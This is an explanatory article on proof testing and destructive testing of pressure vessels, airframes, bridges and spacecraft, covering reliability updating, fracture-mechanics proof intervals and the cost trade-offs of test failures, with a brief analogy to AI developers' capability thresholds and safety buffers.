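# Proof testing and destructive testing when the failure point must not be reached

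## What proof tests and destructive tests are

Proof tests and destructive tests are two ways of finding out whether a structure is strong enough for its work. In a destructive test, engineers load a specimen until it fails and record the load at which it failed. In a proof test, they load the unit that will go into service and check that it survives. They use a load above what they expect the unit to meet in service but below what they expect to make it fail. "Load" here means anything that could make the structure fail, such as weight, pressure or stress.

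An engineer has two steel pressure vessels from the same production run. One will go into service holding gas at a pressure of 100 units, and the other is a spare. In a destructive test, the engineer raises the pressure in the spare until it bursts at 400. This measures the spare's strength but destroys it, and the engineer can apply the result to the other vessel only by arguing that the two were alike. The engineer then proof tests the first vessel by raising its pressure to 150, holding it there and lowering it again. The vessel doesn't break, so its strength is above 150. The test can't show whether that strength is 160, 400 or 600, but the result applies directly to the vessel that will go into service.

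Testing a unit until it bursts measures its strength but leaves it unusable, while a unit that survives a proof load will go into use with only a lower bound on its strength known. How useful that bound is depends on how much strength varies from unit to unit and on whether the test itself damaged the unit.

The same two vessels can carry the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose the designer required the type to withstand 250.

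| Term | Meaning | Vessel in service | Burst specimen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service load, or limit load | The highest load that engineers expect in service | 100 | 100 |
| Proof load | The highest load applied in a proof test | 150 | none |
| Ultimate load | The load that the design must withstand | 250 | 250 |
| Safety factor | Ultimate load divided by service load | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Strength | The load at which this particular structure fails | unknown, above 150 | 400 |
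| Margin | Strength minus service load | unknown, above 50 | 300 |

A designer chooses the safety factor before construction, whereas the margin is a property of one finished structure and is nearly always unknown for a structure in use. The definition of margin also varies between fields. NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022) defines a "margin of safety" as the allowable load divided by the product of limit load and safety factor, minus one. For the vessels above, an allowable load of 400 would give a margin of 400/250 − 1, or 0.6. A NASA margin of zero therefore means that the structure just meets its required factor, while a margin of zero as defined in the table means that it fails at its service load.

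A proof load must also stay well below the load that would cause failure. Too much load makes metal yield, or stretch permanently, so a test can damage a vessel without bursting it. NASA places the proof load above limit load but below yield strength, the most a structure can bear without detrimental yielding. The US rule for one common type of seamless steel gas cylinder, reprinted in J. J. Keller's *Specification 3AA and 3AAX seamless steel cylinders* (2024), requires a check for yielding. The tester holds each cylinder at no less than 5/3 of its service pressure for at least 30 seconds and measures how much it expands. If more than 10 percent of the expansion remains after the pressure is released, the cylinder fails, even if it never leaked.

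### How practice combines the two

Gas cylinders are cheap and numerous, so their makers can do both tests. The simplest case is the throwaway cylinder, such as the kind sold with helium for party balloons. *Specification 39 non-reusable (non-refillable) cylinders*, in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of its federal regulations), requires the maker to proof test every one. The maker must also take one cylinder from the start of each lot, and one from every 1,000 or fewer after that, and fill it with water under rising pressure until it breaks. If any of these breaks below twice the proof pressure, the maker must reject the whole lot. Service pressure may be at most 80 percent of proof pressure. If service pressure is set at 100, every cylinder has therefore survived at least 125, and every sampled cylinder has reached at least 250 before breaking. Many designs will exceed this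 minimum. The rule's example marking, 250/500, means a service pressure of 250 pounds per square inch and a proof pressure of 500, so the sampled cylinders must reach 1,000.

A burst test also shows where and how the metal fails, which a proof test cannot show if the cylinder survives. Under the same rule, a lot can be rejected if the sampled cylinder's break starts in a weld or runs in any direction other than lengthwise along the side wall, even if the cylinder reached the required pressure.

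Bursting one cylinder is evidence about the others in its lot only to the extent that they are alike. The eCFR therefore limits a lot to cylinders made in succession during one production shift of no more than ten hours, with identical size, design, construction, material, heat treatment, finish and quality. Even then, the burst cylinder may not represent every other one. The proof test establishes a minimum strength for each cylinder, while the burst tests support a higher figure for the lot as a whole. A flawed cylinder with a strength of 180 would pass a proof test at 125, and nobody would learn that it fell short of 250 unless it happened to be the one in a thousand that the maker burst. It would still hold its service pressure of 100, at least while new.

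Regulators differ widely on how many units must be tested to destruction. For a type of welded stainless steel cylinder used in aircraft, J. J. Keller's *Specification 4DS welded stainless steel cylinders for aircraft use* gives a rate of one out of every 200 or fewer, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) sets the minimum burst pressure at three times service pressure. For certain thin metal containers, J. J. Keller's *Tests* (2026) gives a rate of one in 25,000. If that container fails, the maker may test ten more chosen at random instead of rejecting the lot immediately.

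Some rules require the maker to destroy a sample without bursting it. For the seamless steel cylinders with the swelling check, the maker crushes one cylinder from each lot of 200 or fewer between wedges to see whether it cracks, and cuts another into strips, which a machine pulls apart to measure the strength of the steel. For service pressures of 900 pounds per square inch and above, the rule in J. J. Keller limits the stress in the wall at proof pressure to 67 percent of that strength. Since proof pressure is at least 5/3 of service pressure, the wall carries at most about 40 percent of the steel's strength in ordinary use. Here the bursting pressure of the whole cylinder is calculated from the strips, which is less direct than bursting a sample cylinder.

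The eCFR's *Requirements for requalification of specification cylinders* sets the intervals at which refillable cylinders must be proof tested again. A proof test establishes a minimum strength only for the day of the test, because steel can corrode and crack afterwards.

An airliner maker can afford to destroy one airframe in testing, but hardly one in every 200. US airworthiness rules in the eCFR define limit loads as the maximum loads expected in service and multiply them by a safety factor, generally 1.5, to get ultimate loads. The structure must carry limit load without detrimental permanent deformation, and ultimate load for at least three seconds without failing. Limit load is well above the loads of ordinary flight. For a heavy airliner, the rules set the limit for upward manoeuvres at no less than 2.5 times the force of gravity. AviationPros' *Boeing 777X's Fuselage Split Dramatically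 During September Stress Test*, a reprint of a 2019 Seattle Times report, gives 1.3 times the force of gravity as the maximum in normal flight and 3.75 times (1.5 × 2.5) as the target of Boeing's test.

Three Boeing tests in that report ended in different ways. In 1995 engineers kept loading the first 777 airframe after it had passed the required level, and its aluminium wings snapped at 1.54 times limit load. With the later 787, Boeing stopped at 1.5 times limit load and eased the wings back down. In September 2019 the 777X, with its wings bent up by more than 28 feet, tore open behind the wing at 1.48 times limit load, and the airframe was a write-off. The 777 and 777X tests each measured the airframe's strength, but the 787 test left open whether the wings would have broken at 1.51 or 2 times limit load. The 787 test was logically a proof test, carried out on an airframe that stood in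 for the ones that would fly.

The 777X result was probably the most informative of the three, because it exposed a weak spot in the keel that Boeing's calculations had missed. An engineer at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, told the newspaper anonymously that Boeing could strengthen that area and show by analysis that the repair covered the missing 1 percent. This fits the FAA's published guidance, *Proof of Structure* (2014), which makes the need for a further test depend on how well the applicant understands the failure.

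Not every new airliner has to go through this. The rules allow structural analysis alone where experience has shown the method to be reliable for that kind of structure. Under the FAA's guidance, a design with new materials or a new arrangement of parts typically needs fresh tests to limit and ultimate load, while a close derivative of an older type may rely on the older type's tests. For example, if an aircraft grows heavier and its maker thickens some parts to match, the original tests can still support the new calculation. For complex modern structures, though, the FAA trusts computer models only after full-scale tests have validated them. Where an applicant relies on tests with no analysis, and the loss of a single part would make the structure fail, the applicant must raise the test load because the test airframe might contain stronger material than the next one built. The increase is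 15 percent for metals unless the applicant can justify another figure.

These sections do not require the maker to load test each airliner it delivers. Cylinder makers burst a few units and proof test all the others, whereas an airliner maker tests one airframe under heavy loads and relies on analysis and controlled manufacture for the rest.

Spacecraft builders choose between these two patterns. For launch vehicles and craft that carry people, NASA normally wants engineers to load a separate structure, identical to the one that will fly, to ultimate load, which is 1.4 times limit load for metal structures. For scientific payloads and other spacecraft, it accepts a cheaper route, in which engineers design the flight structure not to yield below 1.25 times limit load and then test it to 1.2. Both routes require a structure designed to withstand 1.4 times limit load, but on the cheaper one,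 only calculations support its strength between 1.2 and 1.4. NASA's standard says that structural margins "are not directly verified by test". For glass parts such as lenses, where a failure would endanger nobody, the same standard allows an even more cautious option, in which engineers proof test the actual part and treat the proof load as its strength, so the designer may not count on any strength beyond that load.

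### Why engineers stop short of failure

Engineers apply test loads to bridges that carry traffic and to the containments of working nuclear reactors, the steel or concrete shells meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident. But they never run a destructive test to find the load at which either would fail. They avoid destructive tests for three kinds of reasons, which matter because each kind leaves them with different evidence.

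Often a unit can't be tested to failure because it is needed afterwards. A manufacturer can't sell a cylinder it has burst, for example. This is a problem of cost, and manufacturers can solve it by making several units of the same kind, ensuring they are alike, and breaking only some of them.

Sometimes the unit is unique. An old bridge has its own particular steel, repairs and rust, and a science satellite may be the only one of its design. The engineer then has to break something less similar, such as a scale model, a single joint or a strip of the same metal, and calculate from the result how the whole would behave. This evidence is weaker, but the engineer can still study failure. If someone paid for an exact copy of the bridge in an empty field, they could load it until it fell, and the only loss would be their money.

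When the failure itself is intolerable, testing a second copy does not help, because breaking the copy does the harm that the test was meant to prevent. Engineers usually get around this by separating the failure from its consequences. They burst cylinders with water, which stores far less energy under pressure than gas does, and they can split open a model of a reactor containment with no reactor inside it. Airliner tests raise a smaller version of this problem. Broken composite wings could release unhealthy fibres into the air, and the Seattle Times report in AviationPros links this risk to Boeing's decision to stop the 787 test at 1.5 times limit load.

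Where no such separation is possible, the proof test also carries some risk. NASA and the cylinder rules both use proof tests to screen out defective units, so a cylinder that bursts at its proof load is a useful result for the maker. This screening works only if a failure during the test is acceptable. If it is not, the engineer must be confident before the test that the proof load is below the failure point, and must base that confidence on something other than the test.

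Several leading AI developers are in a position that resembles the hard case. They test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone with little training make a biological weapon. Their policies name capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they expect severe harm to become possible unless they add stronger protections. No developer wants to discover a threshold by crossing it without those protections and causing harm. One answer is to act when a test result is still some way below the threshold. The gap left on purpose between that result and the threshold is a safety buffer, and it is much like a proof load and a safety factor. But the makers of cylinders and airliners chose their factors using a long record of broken specimens, and it is an open question whether a buffer can serve the same purpose when nobody has located the threshold.

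## What surviving a proof load shows

After a unit survives a proof load, engineers still have to estimate how likely it is to fail over years of service, as loads vary and the unit ages. They can combine the result statistically with what they know about how strength varies between units, which gives a lower probability of failure than they would estimate without the test. Or they can use fracture mechanics, the study of how cracks grow and cause breaks, to calculate the largest crack the unit could still contain and, from that, a period during which it should not fail. Both calculations need information that a proof test can't supply, and much of it comes from broken specimens.

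### Removing the weakest units

Suppose earlier destructive tests have shown that the strengths of one type of steel beam follow a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The highest load a beam will meet in service also follows a normal distribution, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. A beam fails if that load exceeds its strength. Strength minus load has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of √(15² + 10²), or about 18, so a beam fails if this difference is more than 2.77 standard deviations below its mean. The probability of that is about 0.0028, or 1 in 360.

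The builder now proof tests one beam at 70. That load is two standard deviations below the mean strength, so the chance that the beam breaks in the test is about 0.023. If it holds, its strength can't be below 70. The builder deletes that part of the distribution and scales up the rest, so that the probabilities add up to one again. Write f(r) for the probability density of strength before the test, and F(q) for the probability that strength is below the proof load q. After survival, the density is

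f(r) / (1 − F(q)) for r ≥ q, and 0 for r < q.

*Reliability-Based Analysis and Life-Cycle Management of Load Tests* (Frangopol, Yang and colleagues, 2019) recalculates the probability of failure from this truncated distribution. For every strength above the proof load, it multiplies the new density by the chance that the service load exceeds that strength, then adds up the results by integration. For the beam, the probability of failure is about 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000.

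The test would break only 2.3 percent of beams, but those beams would otherwise cause about 82 percent of the failures in service, so the probability of failure falls more than fivefold for a beam that survives. Survival shows only that a beam is not one of the weakest. The test doesn't make any beam stronger, and it may weaken some by making their cracks grow.

The same calculation for other proof loads gives the following figures.

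| Proof load | Chance that the beam breaks in the test | Failure probability in service if it survives | Failure probability in service, judged from survival alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | none | 0.0028 | no limit |
| 60 | 0.004 | 0.0016 | at most 0.16 |
| 70 | 0.023 | 0.0005 | at most 0.023 |
| 80 | 0.091 | 0.00006 | at most 0.0013 |

The right-hand column is for someone who knows the service loads but not how strong such beams usually are. If a beam has held 70 and has not weakened since, it can fail only under a load above 70, and the chance of such a load is 0.023. (The chance of breaking in the test is also 0.023, but only because 70 is two standard deviations from both means.) That risk of 0.023 is about eight times the 0.0028 that the builder could have quoted before the proof test. So the figure of 0.0005 depends on the beams that broke earlier as well as on the one that survived.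 To reach 0.0005 from survival alone, the builder would need a proof load of about 83, which would break about 13 percent of these beams.

In the doctoral thesis *Structural reliability updating through proof load testing* (Delft University of Technology), De Vries (2026) calls reasoning from survival alone the lower-bound approach and applies it to concrete road bridges. The approach suits bridges in that a bridge carries its own weight both during the test and afterwards, so engineers need only compare the test load with future traffic. The same reasoning underlies the US Manual for Bridge Evaluation, which by default sets the proof load at 1.4 times its standard traffic load.

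Structural engineers usually convert a failure probability into a reliability index, which is the number of standard deviations below the mean at which the tail of a normal distribution has that probability. The beam's index is 2.8 before the test and 3.3 after it. For existing bridges on Dutch highways, de Vries requires an index of at least 4 every year, which means an annual failure probability of at most about 1 in 32,000.

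One of the thesis's case studies, of a hypothetical concrete slab bridge from 1960 with a 10-metre span, shows how much prior knowledge matters. The heaviest traffic in an average year produces a bending moment of 1,150 kilonewton-metres (kNm) in the slab. Using a detailed model of the bridge's strength, de Vries finds that proof loads of 1,800 kNm in 2020 and 2,000 kNm in 2030 keep the index high enough until 2040. A second calculation uses only a rough estimate of the strength, with a standard deviation half as large as the mean. The proof loads must then be 2,000 and 2,100 kNm, and the chance of failure in the first test is about 0.38. Since the bridge is the same in both calculations, the 0.38 reflects how little the engineer knows about its strength, and the test would be hard to justify without a better estimate.

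The initial assumption about the bridge's strength matters less once the bridge has survived the load, but it still affects the result. De Vries tried four rough distributions for the strength and updated each for survival at 1,800 kNm. The resulting reliability index ranged from 3.95 to 4.29, compared with 3.43 for survival alone. These values correspond to yearly failure probabilities of about 1 in 26,000 to 1 in 110,000, compared with about 1 in 3,300 for survival alone. An engineer's choice among the four distributions could therefore change the estimated probability by a factor of about four.

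### When the test load is uncertain

Deleting every strength below 70 makes sense only if the true load on the beam was at least 70. Engineers usually know the weight they place on a bridge to within one or two percent, but they have to calculate how much bending or shear it causes at the critical place. *Structural reliability updating on the basis of proof load testing* (de Vries, Lantsoght and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard deviation of 10 percent for the error in this calculation. A beam with a strength of 66 might survive a nominal load of 70 because the true load was 64.

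The remedy is to weight each strength by the probability that a unit of that strength would have survived. Strengths far below 70 then get almost no weight, those near 70 keep part of theirs, and the sharp edge of the distribution becomes a slope. If the load on the steel beam had a standard deviation of 7 around 70, the failure probability after survival would be about 0.0007 instead of 0.0005. The increase is often smaller for a bridge, because engineers calculate the effects of the test load and of traffic in much the same way. If they overestimate the bending in the test, they probably overestimate it in service too, so the errors partly cancel.

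Another doubt is whether the same structure would pass the same test again. Some practitioners suspect that "you can always pass a proof load test", according to *Reliability of Structures that Pass Imperfect Proof Load Tests* (2019), a conference paper from Western University in Canada. It proposes that engineers first estimate the chance that a repeat of the test would fail, then assign that probability to strengths below the proof load, where a perfect test would leave none. If that chance is 1 percent for the steel beam, and the part of the distribution below 70 keeps its shape, the failure probability after the test is about 0.0015, three times the figure for a perfect test. Even a slight doubt about the test can remove much of its benefit, because very weak beams are so much more likely to fail.

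### Adding measurements to survival

Engineers can learn more from a test than whether the structure survived. As the load on a concrete bridge rises, its cracks open and its steel stretches. If engineers know how wide cracks become in similar concrete shortly before it fails, they can estimate how much more load the bridge would take. After every increase in load, De Vries and colleagues use measurements from the bridge to estimate the ratio of its strength to the load it is carrying, and they rule out strengths too low for it to have survived. Engineers can end the test once the reliability index is high enough.

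De Vries and colleagues tried the method on two cases. The first is a hypothetical slab bridge, 9 metres long and one traffic lane wide, which lacks the steel that normally protects concrete against shear failure, in which a slab typically gives way along a sloping crack near a support. The evidence came from five concrete beams, each resembling a lengthwise strip of the slab. A laboratory had loaded them until they broke while cameras recorded the cracks. For each beam, they divided the load at failure by the load at every earlier step to get the ratio of strength to load at each crack width.

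The proof loads are multiples of the "characteristic" traffic load, which traffic has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding in any year. Engineers relying on survival alone would need a proof load of 1.59 times the characteristic load to show an index of 4 for the slab. With the crack measurements, they would need only 1.26 times, about 20 percent less. The chance of failure during the test would be about 4 percent.

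This demonstrates the calculation more than it tests the method. Nobody loaded a real bridge, so de Vries and colleagues took the expected crack widths from the same five beams. At proof loads of 1.2 to 1.4 times the characteristic load, those cracks average less than 0.05 millimetres, and the camera readings were noisy below about 0.08 millimetres. They therefore fitted a smooth curve, and the result depends heavily on it. Another statistical treatment of the data gave higher reliability, so their curve may be cautious.

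The second case is a real bridge, De Beek, a four-span concrete viaduct from 1963 that crosses a Dutch motorway. In 2015 an assessment found it too weak in bending, and its two traffic lanes were reduced to one. That November, engineers loaded the first span with a pair of axles and raised the load on each axle in five steps, from 300 to 875 kilonewtons, while gauges measured how far the steel at the bottom of the slab stretched. Failure in this test meant yielding of that steel, which would harm the bridge's durability well before it collapsed.

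No laboratory had broken a similar bridge deck, so de Vries and colleagues ran a mathematical model of the slab 100 times with varying dimensions and material strengths. With the measurements, the index reached about 4 at the second load step, which was 1.12 times the characteristic traffic load. Without them, the viaduct would have had to survive 1.55 times the characteristic load, close to the third step, to reach the same index. Stopping at the second step would have cut the proof load by roughly a quarter and avoided most of the risk. By their calculation, the chance of yielding was about 1 in 1,400 at the second step, 1 in 27 at the third and 1 in 5 at the last, which the viaduct also survived.

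The saving at De Beek is less certain than it seems from these figures, because de Vries and colleagues adjusted their model to fit measurements from the same test they used it to interpret. Fixing the model before the test would be a stronger check. In both cases, engineers could use a lower proof load only because they had another source of knowledge about how such concrete fails. For the slab it was five broken beams, and for De Beek it was a model and samples of the viaduct's own concrete and steel.

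### What one unit's survival implies for another

As with gas cylinders, a builder who tests a few beams can trust the rest only to the extent that they are alike. Engineers can measure this likeness by the correlation between the beams' strengths, which describes how much more likely one beam is to be strong if another is. Each beam's strength has a part it shares with its lot and a part of its own. If the two parts vary independently, the correlation is the shared part's variance divided by the total variance.

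Suppose the builder tests beam A at 70 and it survives. Beam B is an untested beam of the same type. Under the same distributions as before, the probability that beam B will fail in service is as follows.

| Correlation between the two strengths | Failure probability of untested beam B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0028 |
| 0.5 | 0.0022 |
| 0.9 | 0.0009 |
| 1 | 0.0005 |

With no correlation, the builder learns nothing about beam B. With a correlation of 0.5, beam B's failure probability falls by only a fifth. The builder learns much about one beam from testing another only when nearly all of the variation lies between lots. Grigoriu and Hall (1984), in *Probabilistic Models for Proof Load Testing*, came to the same conclusion for whole lots of components. Testing a sample was almost as good as testing every component when strengths were highly correlated. If strengths were uncorrelated, testing was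 pointless unless the engineers tested every component. In their example, one lot of roof trusses had moderately high correlation, and load tests on two trusses in place made more expensive tests unnecessary.

If the correlation is good but not perfect, engineers can compensate by loading the tested parts more heavily. De Vries calculates how much more for bridges made of separate 10-metre concrete slabs, treating each place where a slab might fail as a component. If engineers test one component out of ten for bending, they must raise the proof load by 25 percent above what that component alone would need. For shear the increase is 76 percent, because resistance to shear varies more from place to place. Testing two out of ten reduces the increases to 16 and 49 percent. If the components differ too much, no increase in load can show that the untested ones are safe, and engineers have to divide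 them into more uniform groups.

A well-chosen load can also test several parts of a structure together. De Vries considers a hypothetical bridge with two connected spans and 19 places where it might fail in bending or shear. Three tests, with loads 7 to 8 percent higher than separate tests would need, raise the reliability index of each place to at least 4. The bridge as a whole fails if any one of these places does. Its index rises from 1.7 to 3.6, which means its yearly probability of failure falls from about 1 in 22 to 1 in 6,300. The initial probability is high because the calculation assumes little prior knowledge of the bridge's strength.

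Ordinary service provides the same kind of evidence. *Reliability of Service‐Proven Structures* (1988) treats the loads a structure has already carried as a series of small proof tests, and finds that gross errors in its strength become less likely the longer it survives. De Vries finds that the first year of traffic adds the most evidence. But this reasoning assumes that the structure's strength stays roughly constant. If the metal is slowly cracking, a load it carried ten years ago is weak evidence of what it can carry now, and engineers need to know how fast the strength is falling.

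### Cracks and the guaranteed life

Tiffany and Masters of Boeing addressed this problem for pressure vessels and rocket cases in *Applied Fracture Mechanics* (1965). AFGROW's *Proof Test Determinations*, part of an online edition of the US Air Force's handbook on damage-tolerant design, credits them with first suggesting that a proof test could serve as an inspection for cracks. Engineers first used the idea on rocket motor cases and tanks after numerous missile launches failed at Cape Canaveral. The Air Force took it up partly because other inspection methods could not reliably find cracks almost large enough to cause failure.

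A large crack breaks a vessel at a lower stress than a small one does. For each proof stress, there is therefore a crack size above which the vessel would break during the test, and a vessel that survives has no cracks larger than that. Service stress is lower than proof stress, so any remaining crack must grow before it can break the vessel. AFGROW's *Description of the Proof Test Method* defines the minimum safe interval as the time this growth would take from the largest crack that could have survived the test. Most vessels will last longer because their cracks start smaller.

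The handbook works through an example with a steel pressure vessel 40 inches in diameter, with a wall 0.4 inch thick. Its operating pressure is 2,000 pounds per square inch (psi), which puts the wall under a stress of 100 ksi, or 100,000 psi. The vessel has a semicircular crack of unknown depth in the wall. The severity of the stress around the crack's edge is given by the stress intensity

K = 1.12 × (2/π) × σ√(πa),

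where σ is the stress in the wall and a is the depth of the crack. The steel breaks when K reaches its toughness, which is 90 ksi√in in this example. (The unit combines stress with the square root of a length, as the formula does.) Solving for the crack depth gives a = 0.626 × (K/σ)², with K set to the toughness. The largest crack that can survive the test therefore grows with the square of the toughness and shrinks with the square of the proof stress.

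When a crack breaks through the wall at operating pressure, it changes shape, and its K rises from about 80, by this formula, to about 112. That is above the toughness, so the vessel bursts, although a K of 80 would suggest only a leak. The handbook therefore works backwards from a depth of 0.4 inch. The vessel fills and empties five times a day, and each cycle extends the crack a little. When K is above 65, corrosion under stress extends it further. AFGROW's *Examples* adds the two effects and gets these times to failure.

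| Crack depth (inches) | Time until the vessel bursts (days) |
|---|---|
| 0.189 | 861 |
| 0.225 | 543 |
| 0.264 | 275 |
| 0.307 | 160 |
| 0.352 | 70 |
| 0.400 | 0 |

The owner plans to repeat the proof test every year. To allow for errors, the handbook calls for a life of twice the interval between tests, which is two years here. A crack 0.20 inch deep takes about that long to burst the vessel, so the test must break any vessel with a deeper crack. The formula gives the required stress as 90 / (1.12 × (2/π) × √(0.20π)), or about 159 ksi. That is 1.59 times the operating stress, so the proof pressure is about 3,200 psi. The steel yields at roughly 200 ksi, so the test should not permanently stretch the vessel as a whole. A vessel that survives the test should last at least two more years.

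Suppose the steel is tougher than the engineers believed, with a toughness of 100 instead of 90. The guarantee is then weaker, because deeper cracks can survive the test. At a proof stress of 159 ksi, cracks up to 0.626 × (100/159)², or about 0.25 inch deep, can survive. A crack of that depth bursts the vessel after about one year. The extra toughness doesn't delay the burst, because K still jumps to 112 when the crack breaks through, which is above 100. An 11 percent error in the toughness therefore removes the safety factor of two on the vessel's life, and the vessel could burst at about the time of its next test.

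When engineers use a proof test to rule out cracks, the cautious assumption is that the material is tough, whereas most strength calculations cautiously assume it is weak. This is because tough steel can pass the test with a larger crack in it. US military guidance quoted by AFGROW therefore requires an "upper-bound" of the toughness data. If engineers take 100 as the upper bound for this vessel and want to rule out cracks deeper than 0.20 inch, they must raise the proof stress to about 177 ksi, nearly 90 percent of the stress at which the steel yields.

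The upper bound on toughness is hard to establish. For common aerospace alloys, the military's standard reference gives the average, lowest and highest measured toughness. These figures have less statistical backing than the ones for yield strength, so the engineer and the customer have to agree on a bound. Toughness is measured by breaking cracked specimens. If too few have been broken, the highest measured value may be well below the toughness of the steel in the vessel, and the vessel's calculated life will then be too long.

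Testing in the cold can sometimes give a longer guarantee without a higher load, because some steels become less tough at low temperatures and smaller cracks then break them. In AFGROW's example of a part with a crack at the edge of a hole, a test at room temperature must reach 1.23 times the operating stress to rule out cracks longer than 0.05 inch, but a test at −40°F must reach only 1.08 times. The Air Force used cold testing on the F-111, whose steel wing fittings could contain flaws from forging. After every 1,000 hours of flight, engineers bent the wings upwards at −40°F. The method would not work for aluminium alloys, whose toughness hardly changes with temperature.

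The test also has to provoke the kind of damage engineers are worried about. On the C-141 transport aircraft, hydrogen trapped in the landing gear during refurbishment could start cracks that took time to develop. These cracks might not have appeared under a brief proof load, so engineers kept the gear under a steady load for 500 hours.

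## When a proof test costs more than it saves

The calculations so far have covered units that survive their proof tests, but before running a test, an engineer must also account for the units it will break. Some of them would have failed in service, probably at much greater cost. The others would have worked without trouble, because no load in service would have been high enough to break them.

### The break-even condition

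Suppose a failure in the test costs c_t and a failure in service costs c_s. Both costs can include injuries and deaths as well as money, as long as the engineer measures everything on the same scale. To keep the first calculation simple, assume the test is free to run, doesn't damage the units that survive it, and gives the engineer no information about other units. Call a unit "weak" if it can't hold the proof load.

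Without a test, the expected cost of putting a unit into service is c_s multiplied by the probability that it fails there. With a test, the engineer pays c_t whenever the unit is weak, but no longer pays c_s for the weak units that would have failed in service. The test is worth running if

c_s × P(weak and would fail in service) > c_t × P(weak).

Dividing both sides by c_s × P(weak) gives

c_t / c_s < P(would fail in service, given that it is weak).

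For the steel beams of the previous section and a proof load of 70, the chance that a beam is weak is 0.0228. The chance that it is weak and would also fail in service is 0.0023, so the right-hand side is about 0.10. The test is worth running only if breaking a beam in the test costs less than a tenth as much as breaking one in service.

Out of 10,000 untested beams, about 28 would fail in service. Testing them all at 70 would prevent about 23 of those failures, leaving about 5, but would break about 228 beams in the test yard. That is worthwhile if a beam breaking in the yard costs only the price of the steel. But if a failure in the test is as bad as one in service, c_t / c_s is 1, and the test can never be worthwhile on these terms, because it breaks some weak units that would have survived in service.

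A proof test can break a weak unit that would have been harmless in service. In *An Analysis of a 100 te Storage Vessel*, Smith calculated that a 100-tonne tank for liquefied petroleum gas would break if a crack in its steel plate reached 84 millimetres at operating pressure or 56 millimetres at test pressure. A tank with a 70-millimetre crack would therefore break in the test, although it could have held its operating pressure as long as the crack didn't grow.

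The same reasoning gives the best proof load. Raising the load slightly breaks a few more units, which are stronger than those already broken, and this is worthwhile only while their chance of failing in service is above c_t / c_s. For the beams, if a failure in the test costs a tenth as much as one in service, the best proof load is about 63, and a test at 70 only breaks even. If it costs a hundredth as much, the best load is about 73, and if a thousandth, about 81. In *Significant Issues in Proof Testing*, a report for NASA, Chell, McClung and colleagues (1994) also expect the best proof load to rise as tests and test failures become cheaper.

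Running the test also costs money. Even if broken beams cost nothing, testing a beam at 70 saves only 0.0023 × c_s on average, so the test must cost less than about 1/440 of what a failure in service costs. A test that seldom breaks the units it is meant to catch saves even less. Chell and colleagues warn that large cracks in tough, ductile metals can survive a proof load, in which case a simple inspection may be cheaper and more effective. In *Proof Testing Aluminum and Titanium Thin-Walled Tubes for Aerospace Applications*, Davis, McElroy and colleagues simulated aluminium tubes with semicircular cracks. The tubes failed at almost the same pressure whether the crack went halfway through the wall or 99 percent of the way, so an engineer would learn very little about such a crack from a proof test.

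### Other units and other choices

A failure during a test can do more good than harm if the test reveals something about other units. In population-based monitoring, engineers use data from one structure to manage similar ones. *Towards risk-informed PBSHM* (2023) notes that it may sometimes be best to let a structure fail, because the data from its failure could improve decisions about the rest.

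Suppose that every beam in a lot has the same unknown strength and that each will meet its own service load. If one beam breaks in a test at 70, the builder can withdraw the others. If the whole lot had gone into service, about one beam in ten would have failed. When withdrawing beams costs little, testing one is therefore worthwhile if the lot contains more than ten, even if a failure in the test is as bad as one in service. The lot would have to be larger if the strengths were only partly alike. The argument also requires that one failure be tolerable, and it does not help an engineer who has only one unit.

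An engineer can also decide not to use a doubtful unit. In an example from *Bayesian Network Enhanced with Structural Reliability Methods* (2012), replacing a structure costs 10,000 and a failure costs 100,000, so replacement pays if the probability of failure is above 0.1. The structure had only ten years of service left, which favoured keeping it. The paper then calculates the value of measuring the structure's strength, which is zero unless at least one possible result would change the decision.

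The option of scrapping the unit makes a proof test harder to justify, because the test must now be better than both scrapping the unit and using it untested. If c_t equals c_s, using the unit untested is still better than testing it. If a rule forbids untested use, the builder must choose between testing the beam and buying a new one that needs no test. Even with c_t equal to c_s, the test is cheaper if the new beam costs more than about 2.4 percent of c_s. Bridge owners can face a similar choice when calculations alone can't show that an old bridge is strong enough for its traffic.

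The most useful change is to stop the test before the unit breaks. If c_t equals c_s and retiring a weak beam costs little, the test at 70 saves more than it costs as long as engineers recognise more than nine in ten of the weak beams in time. Whether they can depends on how reliable the warning signs are.

Kapoor, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *A decision theoretic approach towards planning of proof load tests*, worked out the costs for a hypothetical bridge tested in the 85th year of a 100-year life. The test costs 0.1 percent of the price of the bridge, and a collapse during or after the test costs the full price. They found that testing paid even without monitoring, and that the best load was then 1.2 times the characteristic traffic load. This seems to contradict the break-even condition because they add up the chance of collapse in each remaining year separately, so a very weak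 bridge can count as collapsing several times. If it could collapse only once, the unmonitored test would not pay.

In a second version of their plan, engineers measure how the bridge responds and apply the higher load only if the response is within a set limit. With the best limit, they would apply it in 99.2 percent of cases. Kapoor and colleagues also assume that the engineers know the statistical distribution of the bridge's strength. They expect that the best proof load would be higher if the engineers didn't know it.

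### Making a failed test cheap

Rules often fix the proof load. According to Davis and colleagues, NASA requires pressurised spacecraft hardware to be tested to at least 1.5 times its maximum design pressure. Engineers must then make testing worthwhile mainly by reducing c_t, which includes damage to the test equipment and surroundings as well as the loss of the unit. This cost can be very large. Chell and colleagues cite a test at the Hinkley Point A power station in which a disc broke catastrophically while spinning above its normal speed.

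For pressure vessels, the main remedy is to fill the vessel with water. Water hardly compresses, so the pump does little work on it and the water has little energy to release if the vessel bursts. The energy in a volume V of water at pressure p is approximately

p²V / 2K,

where K is the water's resistance to compression, about 2,200 megapascals. A cubic metre at 10 megapascals, or about 100 times atmospheric pressure, therefore stores about 23 kilojoules. Gas stores far more because it can expand so much. If air at pressure p bursts out and expands to atmospheric pressure p₀ without exchanging heat, it releases

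(pV / 0.4) × [1 − (p₀/p)^0.286].

For the same volume and pressure, this is about 18 megajoules, or 800 times as much as the water stores. That equals the energy of more than four kilograms of TNT. The stretched steel of the vessel adds a little energy in both cases.

British investigators depended on this difference when they tested the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner. Two Comets had broken up in flight in early 1954, killing 56 people. The investigators put a whole fuselage in a tank, filled both with water, and repeatedly pumped more into the fuselage to imitate the cabin pressure of successive flights. If they had used air, the fuselage would have burst much as the two aircraft had, according to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*.

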